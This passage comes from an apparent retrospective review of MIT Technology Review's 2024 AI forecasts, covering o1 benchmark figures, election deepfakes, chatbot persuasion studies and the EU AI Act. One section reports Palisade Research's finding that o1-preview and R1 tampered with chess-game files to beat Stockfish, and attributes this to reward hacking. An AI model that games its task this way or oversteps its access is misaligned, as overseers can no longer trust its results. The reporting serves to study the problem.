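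The poem is a good test for a newsletter because anyone can understand the task and check the result. It also suits o1. Language models read text in pieces that often contain several letters, which makes counting letters difficult, and a model that answers immediately can't draft a line, count and revise. A single poem is only an anecdote, so for firmer evidence O'Donnell turned to OpenAI's own figures. He reported that o1 was 83.3% accurate on "math olympiad questions", against 13.4% for GPT-4o, and 78% accurate on doctoral-level science questions, against 56.1%.

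Those numbers match OpenAI's post, but they do not describe the performance available in ChatGPT that week. The maths questions came from the AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the science questions from a benchmark called GPQA Diamond. The full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, scored 83.3% when it answered each question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer.

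| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME maths, one try | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME maths, vote of 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA science, one try | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA science, vote of 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
| Codeforces programming, percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |

Someone who asked o1-preview each maths question once could thus expect a score of about 45%, little more than half of what the newsletter suggested. The programming result is also lower for o1-preview, which beat 62% of human competitors rather than 89%. O'Donnell also repeated OpenAI's claim that the model would rank among the top 500 students in the country. That claim relied on a third method, in which o1 wrote 1,000 answers to each question and a separate scoring program chose among them, which raised the maths score to 93%.

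Majority voting works because right answers tend to agree with one another, while wrong ones often differ. Suppose, in an invented exam of 15 questions, a model is right 90% of the time on eleven of them. On two others, it is right half the time, and its wrong answers are scattered. On the last two, it is right 10% of the time and usually makes the same mistake. Its expected score on a single try is 9.9 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 11.1 correct answers, or 74%. If it instead answers each question 64 times and submits the most common answer, it will almost certainly get the first eleven right. It will also get the next two, because about 32 of the 64 answers will be right and only a few will share any one mistake. It will miss the last two, because the repeated mistake will be the most common answer. The score rises to 13 out of 15, or 87%.

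Voting hardly changed o1's science score, probably because GPQA is multiple choice. With four options, wrong answers fall on the same few letters, whereas on AIME they can be spread over the whole numbers from 0 to 999. The newsletter's science figure is therefore a fair guide to o1's score on a single try, and even to o1-preview's. But it is an average, and o1's scores varied widely by subject. On one try it got 92.8% in physics but only 64.7% in chemistry.

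The advance was still real. With one try per question for each model, o1-preview solved nearly five times as many of the maths problems as GPT-4o. O'Donnell was right that the model was a big deal, and the magazine had good grounds for including reasoning models in its forecasts for 2025. But he could have made the same case with figures that applied to the product on sale.

### The price and the sceptics

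O'Donnell told readers that developers would pay three times as much for o1 as for GPT-4o, but this compares only the input prices, $15 and $5 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). Forrester also gives the output prices, $60 and $15 per million, and points out that customers pay for the tokens o1 uses in its hidden thinking. For a question and an answer of 500 tokens each, GPT-4o would cost one cent. If o1-preview first wrote 2,000 hidden tokens, billed as output, it would cost almost 16 cents, so comparing input prices alone can greatly understate the difference.

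The newsletter covered the limits of the tests better. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London advised readers to be skeptical of OpenAI's comparisons between o1 and people, because it is very hard to compare how models and people solve problems. OpenAI had also cautioned that its result did not mean o1 was more capable than someone with a doctorate "in all respects". François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, wrote that the model still fell short at open-ended reasoning.

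The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2024) quoted that week, gave a more concrete version of Chollet's objection. Tao found that o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution with many hints, but it did not come up with the key ideas on its own and made some serious mistakes. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" and said earlier models had been more like an incompetent one.

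### Later evidence

O'Donnell called o1 one of the first signs that language models might soon become "genuinely helpful companions" to human researchers. That assessment has held up well. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, which scored 87.7% on the GPQA Diamond benchmark, about ten points more than o1. But a high exam score does not make a model useful in research, because somebody already knows the answers to exam questions.

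Open problems are a stronger test. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic checker scores each version, and the best are improved further. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that had stood since 1969. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, but the system came up with the new method. That is closer to the key ideas Tao had found missing in o1, so his description, though accurate in September 2024, soon went out of date.

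In March 2025 MIT Technology Review reported on a less welcome result of the new training in a story headed *AI reasoning models can cheat to win chess games*. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had told several models to beat Stockfish, a much stronger chess program, and had given them access to the computer running the game. In 45 of its 122 games, o1-preview tried to win by hacking, for instance by overwriting the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, tried in 11 of 74. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers nudged them.

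A likely explanation is the way such models are trained. A program that scores only the final result rewards any route to it, including ones its designers would have ruled out had they thought of them. OpenAI had already mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking", the usual name for this behaviour, when it announced o1. The experiment made cheating easier than in most settings, because the models faced an almost unbeatable opponent and could alter the game, but nobody had asked o1-preview to tamper with the board. The magazine also wrote in its summary line that there was "no way to stop them". This was fair as a description of training, since no known method reliably removed the tendency, but it went too far if it meant that developers could not restrict a model's access to the game files.

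## Elections and the European AI Act

Heikkilä predicted that AI-generated election disinformation "will be everywhere" as a record number of people voted in 2024. This was the only one of MIT Technology Review's forecasts for the year that it later withdrew. She mostly meant deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered video, images or audio that pass for recordings of real people. Two presidential candidates in Argentina had already attacked their opponents with AI-generated pictures and videos. In Slovakia, faked clips of a liberal party leader joking about child pornography and threatening to raise the price of beer had spread very widely.

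The forecast was about how common such fakes would be. MIT Technology Review was more careful about whether they would change votes. Heikkilä wrote that it was hard to say how much her examples had influenced any result, although she thought the consequences could be severe. Much of the later argument failed to separate how common fakes were from how much they affected votes, even though a campaign can be full of fakes that change nobody's vote, and one well-timed fake could in principle decide a close race.

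Criticism began before the election results were in. The New Republic's *Stop overhyping AI threats 2024 election* quoted MIT Technology Review's forecast alongside warnings from Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and the author Yuval Noah Harari.

### Why voters are hard to move

On 3 September 2024 the magazine itself published the opposing case, an opinion piece by three outside researchers, Felix Simon, Keegan McBride and Sacha Altay. MIT Technology Review's *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) argued that the early warnings had ignored decades of research on persuasion. The full text is also available as Government Technology's *Is the Impact of AI on the Election Being Overblown?*

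The three argued that a fake can affect a vote only if it reaches voters, who already face far more material than they can read, and if those voters believe it. People mostly accept claims that suit their existing politics. Even then, new information usually shifts opinions only slightly and seldom changes what people do. Age, class, values and upbringing matter more to a vote than any single message. They also doubted that AI would make personalised messages much more powerful, because voters notice and dislike heavily tailored messages. Campaign staff gave a similar account and said they used AI mainly for dull jobs such as fundraising.

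The argument's strength is that most of it applies to any propaganda, whether or not AI made it. The evidence specific to AI was thinner. Some came from Meta, which owns Facebook and, as the writers acknowledged, has an interest in playing the problem down. Some came from a May report by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to TechInformed, the institute found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. It also found no clear sign that results had departed from the polls' predictions.

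That comparison with polls can detect only a large effect. Polls often miss by several points, as they did in the UK in July 2024, when they overstated Labour's lead. If deepfakes had swayed one voter in a hundred, the effect would have been indistinguishable from ordinary polling error.

### Counting the fakes

The Turing Institute's next study was narrower. Sam Stockwell, a researcher there, went through news articles and other public reports of AI misuse around the UK, French and European Parliament elections of summer 2024. Heikkilä reported his findings for the magazine that September. Stockwell had found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK campaign and 11 in the other two combined, figures that also appear in IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). (Heikkilä gave the study period as May to August,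 and the IET, an engineering institution, gives it as June and July.)

These numbers are good evidence about fakes that went viral in public, but they reveal little about fakes in private messaging groups, where journalists rarely look. The study also did not measure whether fakes changed anyone's vote, which would have required comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who did not. Stockwell therefore wrote in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, a submission to the British Parliament in January 2025, that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI falsehoods had meaningfully affected results in 2024. He doubted a large effect because there was little such material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed it often agreed with it already.

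The Turing Institute's November report found "far higher" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US campaign than in the other elections it had studied, though the volumes were still moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The opinion piece had said the trend was unlikely to change in the US, so it somewhat underestimated the volume.

The most useful analysis came from two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024's elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. These were most often campaigns improving their own material, for instance by translating a speech. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor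 and Narayanan first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, but later corrected this to half. Excluding four financial scams gives 39 of 74, a bare majority.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using an actor, an impersonator or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. The makers of one Indian video cut out the word "not" to make the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory. Researchers call such conventional edits cheap fakes. During the US election, the News Literacy Project, which teaches people to judge news, recorded cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

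A few hundred dollars is still much more than an AI fake costs. The best-known American fake of the year was a robocall in President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. With $900, someone could buy three fakes at $300 each or 900 at $1. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that production was never the bottleneck, because AI does not make it cheaper to put a fake in front of voters, and 900 fakes compete for the same attention as three. Their argument is persuasive for material posted publicly but weaker for fakes aimed at small groups, where making a separate version for each group used to be the main expense.

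AI may also matter more in small elections. Jason Palmer, an unknown candidate, beat Biden by 51 votes to 40 in the Democratic contest in American Samoa, partly thanks to AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video, according to Schneier on Security. A candidate can win a race that small without persuading many people. Stockwell also thinks local races are more exposed, because fewer fact-checkers watch them and voters have less fixed opinions about the candidates.

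In January 2025 MIT Technology Review said that "happily" it had got the forecast wrong, and that political deepfakes had been "thin on the ground". That is fair for deceptive deepfakes, at least those that were recorded, but goes too far for political deepfakes in general. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) report in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that deceptive examples are only a fraction of those circulating online, even around elections. Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, won the presidency with the help of cuddly AI-generated cartoons of himself. AI was common in politics in 2024, but much of the content made with it wasn't meant to pass as real.

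### The liar's dividend

Counts of deepfakes leave out the harm caused by the "liar's dividend", the advantage people gain from being able to dismiss genuine but embarrassing evidence as AI-generated. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was an AI fake. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) lists a growing tendency to dismiss real campaign photos among the year's few widely reported AI incidents.

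A politician shown taking a bribe on video can claim the video is a deepfake. Both a guilty politician and a framed one would say this, so the denial gives viewers no information, and they have to rely on how often they think such videos are fake. The denial helps the politician little if viewers think one in a hundred is fake, but leaves them with considerable doubt if they think one in three is.

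The size of the dividend therefore depends on how common people believe deepfakes are, and a year of warnings that fakes would be everywhere can raise it even if few appear. Simon, McBride and Altay argued in September that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in elections. The same suspicion can also harm innocent people. During the UK campaign, people wrongly claimed that a Reform party candidate did not exist, because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. None of this appears in the magazine's retraction.

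Election results also don't show the harm to individuals. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom said it distressed them. He worries that it could discourage other women from standing for office.

### Chatbots that argue back

In the 2024 elections, people mainly encountered AI as fake video and audio. In December 2025, two large experiments tested chatbots that argue with voters and answer their objections.

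The first study, published in Nature, took place before national elections in three countries. In the US, about 2,300 people rated their support for Trump or Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their choice. They then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one candidate. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged ten points.

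The second experiment, published in Science, investigated what makes chatbots persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. Models told only to be persuasive shifted opinions by about 8 percentage points. Models told to supply many facts shifted them by nearly 11, but more of their claims were false. David Rand of MIT, who worked on both studies, explained that a model that must keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

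Larger models were also more persuasive. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a gain of about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, or about 3.2 points for a hundredfold increase. The increase is slow, but it is evidence against the claim in the magazine's 2024 opinion piece that larger systems would not automatically persuade better.

MIT Technology Review covered both studies when they appeared and reported that chatbots could sway voters better than political advertisements. The experiments support this comparison. On policy questions, professionally made video adverts typically shift opinions by about 4.5 points, while a chatbot arguing about the legalisation of psychedelics shifted them by 10 to 14. Altay accepted that the effects were much bigger than those of ordinary campaigning, and compared them to those of one-to-one conversations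 with experts.

He and Simon still think that AI will have little influence on who wins. In July 2025, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in 2024. Simon then responded to the British study in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*. He noted that the researchers had paid people to talk to the models, and that it is unclear whether anyone would do so otherwise. People also avoid or discount sources they distrust, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and news organisations will erode trust in them.

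The effect on an election depends mainly on how many voters have such a conversation. Suppose that 2% of a country's voters do and that one in twenty of them switches sides. Then 0.1% of voters switch, which changes the gap between two candidates by 0.2 points, enough to decide only a very close election. If 40% of voters had the conversation, the gap would change by 4 points, which could change the result of most elections.

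Simon's objection applies most to a campaign's own chatbot, which voters would have to seek out, and less to an assistant they already use. Knowing they were in an experiment could also have made participants easier or harder to persuade. Nature Asia (2025) points out that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made them wary, in which case a bot that hid its purpose could be more persuasive.

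Campaigns have started using AI to contact voters directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites an NPR story from July 2026 about AI in political text messages and a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. The case study is marketing and proves little. But text messages make it easier to reach voters, who do not have to seek them out. The US midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote since the two experiments appeared. To find out whether such tools changed votes there, researchers would need campaigns to send the messages to a random selection of voters, and then compare turnout and opinions with those of voters left out. Counting deepfakes would not measure this effect.

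Older problems also persist. CETaS, the Turing Institute's security centre, describes AI-enabled scams, attempts to depress turnout and more sophisticated disinformation in the 2025 elections.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. It also classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as "high-risk", except those whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign. A chatbot built to talk people out of supporting a candidate would therefore face some of the Act's strictest requirements.

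The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, by the count in Linklaters' *EU*. Its basic idea is that duties depend on what an AI system is for. Most systems, such as spam filters, carry no obligations, according to SCL's summary, *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024).

The AI Act bans a few practices outright, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, scraping the internet for photographs to build face-recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, except in cases such as searching for kidnap victims or preventing a terrorist attack. A company that breaks these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

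The Act permits high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses creditworthiness or helps run a power grid, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling one, makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

The Act's transparency duties cover everyday products. Chatbot developers must ensure people know they are talking to a machine, and developers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated.

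General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have separate rules because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Their developers must document how they built the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for safety and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of parameters times the number of pieces of training text. By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

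### Checking the magazine's guide

Heikkilä published a guide to the Act in March 2024, the week after the European Parliament approved it. Much of the guide is accurate, including its explanations of deepfake labelling, the police exceptions and the extra duties for the most powerful models. But she got the timetable wrong. She described Parliament's vote as the law's last bureaucratic hurdle, expected the Act to enter into force in May, and said bans would follow by the end of the year.

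After Parliament's vote, the text still needed linguistic checks, approval by the member states' governments and publication, followed by a 20-day wait, as Slaughter and May's *Are you ready for the EU AI Act?* explained that day. The governments approved it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August, as the European Commission's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) announced. The bans applied six months later, from 2 February 2025. Heikkilä's error probably harmed few readers. Her second date was wrong mainly because her first one was, since six months from May would have fallen in November.

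Her description of high-risk AI was a worse mistake. The guide said that uses posing a high risk to people's rights, in areas such as healthcare, education and policing, would be "outlawed" by the end of 2024, but the Act regulates those uses rather than banning them. A hospital manager who believed the guide might have thought that diagnostic software would soon be illegal, when its maker had years to prepare the paperwork. A school could have made the same mistake about exam-marking software. The guide did describe the banned practices separately, so an attentive reader could have noticed the inconsistency.

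MIT Technology Review does not seem to have published a report of its own when the law entered into force on 1 August. Little changed in practice that day because none of the main duties applied yet, but the deadlines for meeting them are counted from that date.

The EU has since delayed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The amendment that did so, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to start, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

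| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on nudification apps | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and influencing votes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

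Because of the delay, a campaign could use a persuasive chatbot in France's presidential election, due in spring 2027, more than half a year before the Act's high-risk duties apply to the chatbot.
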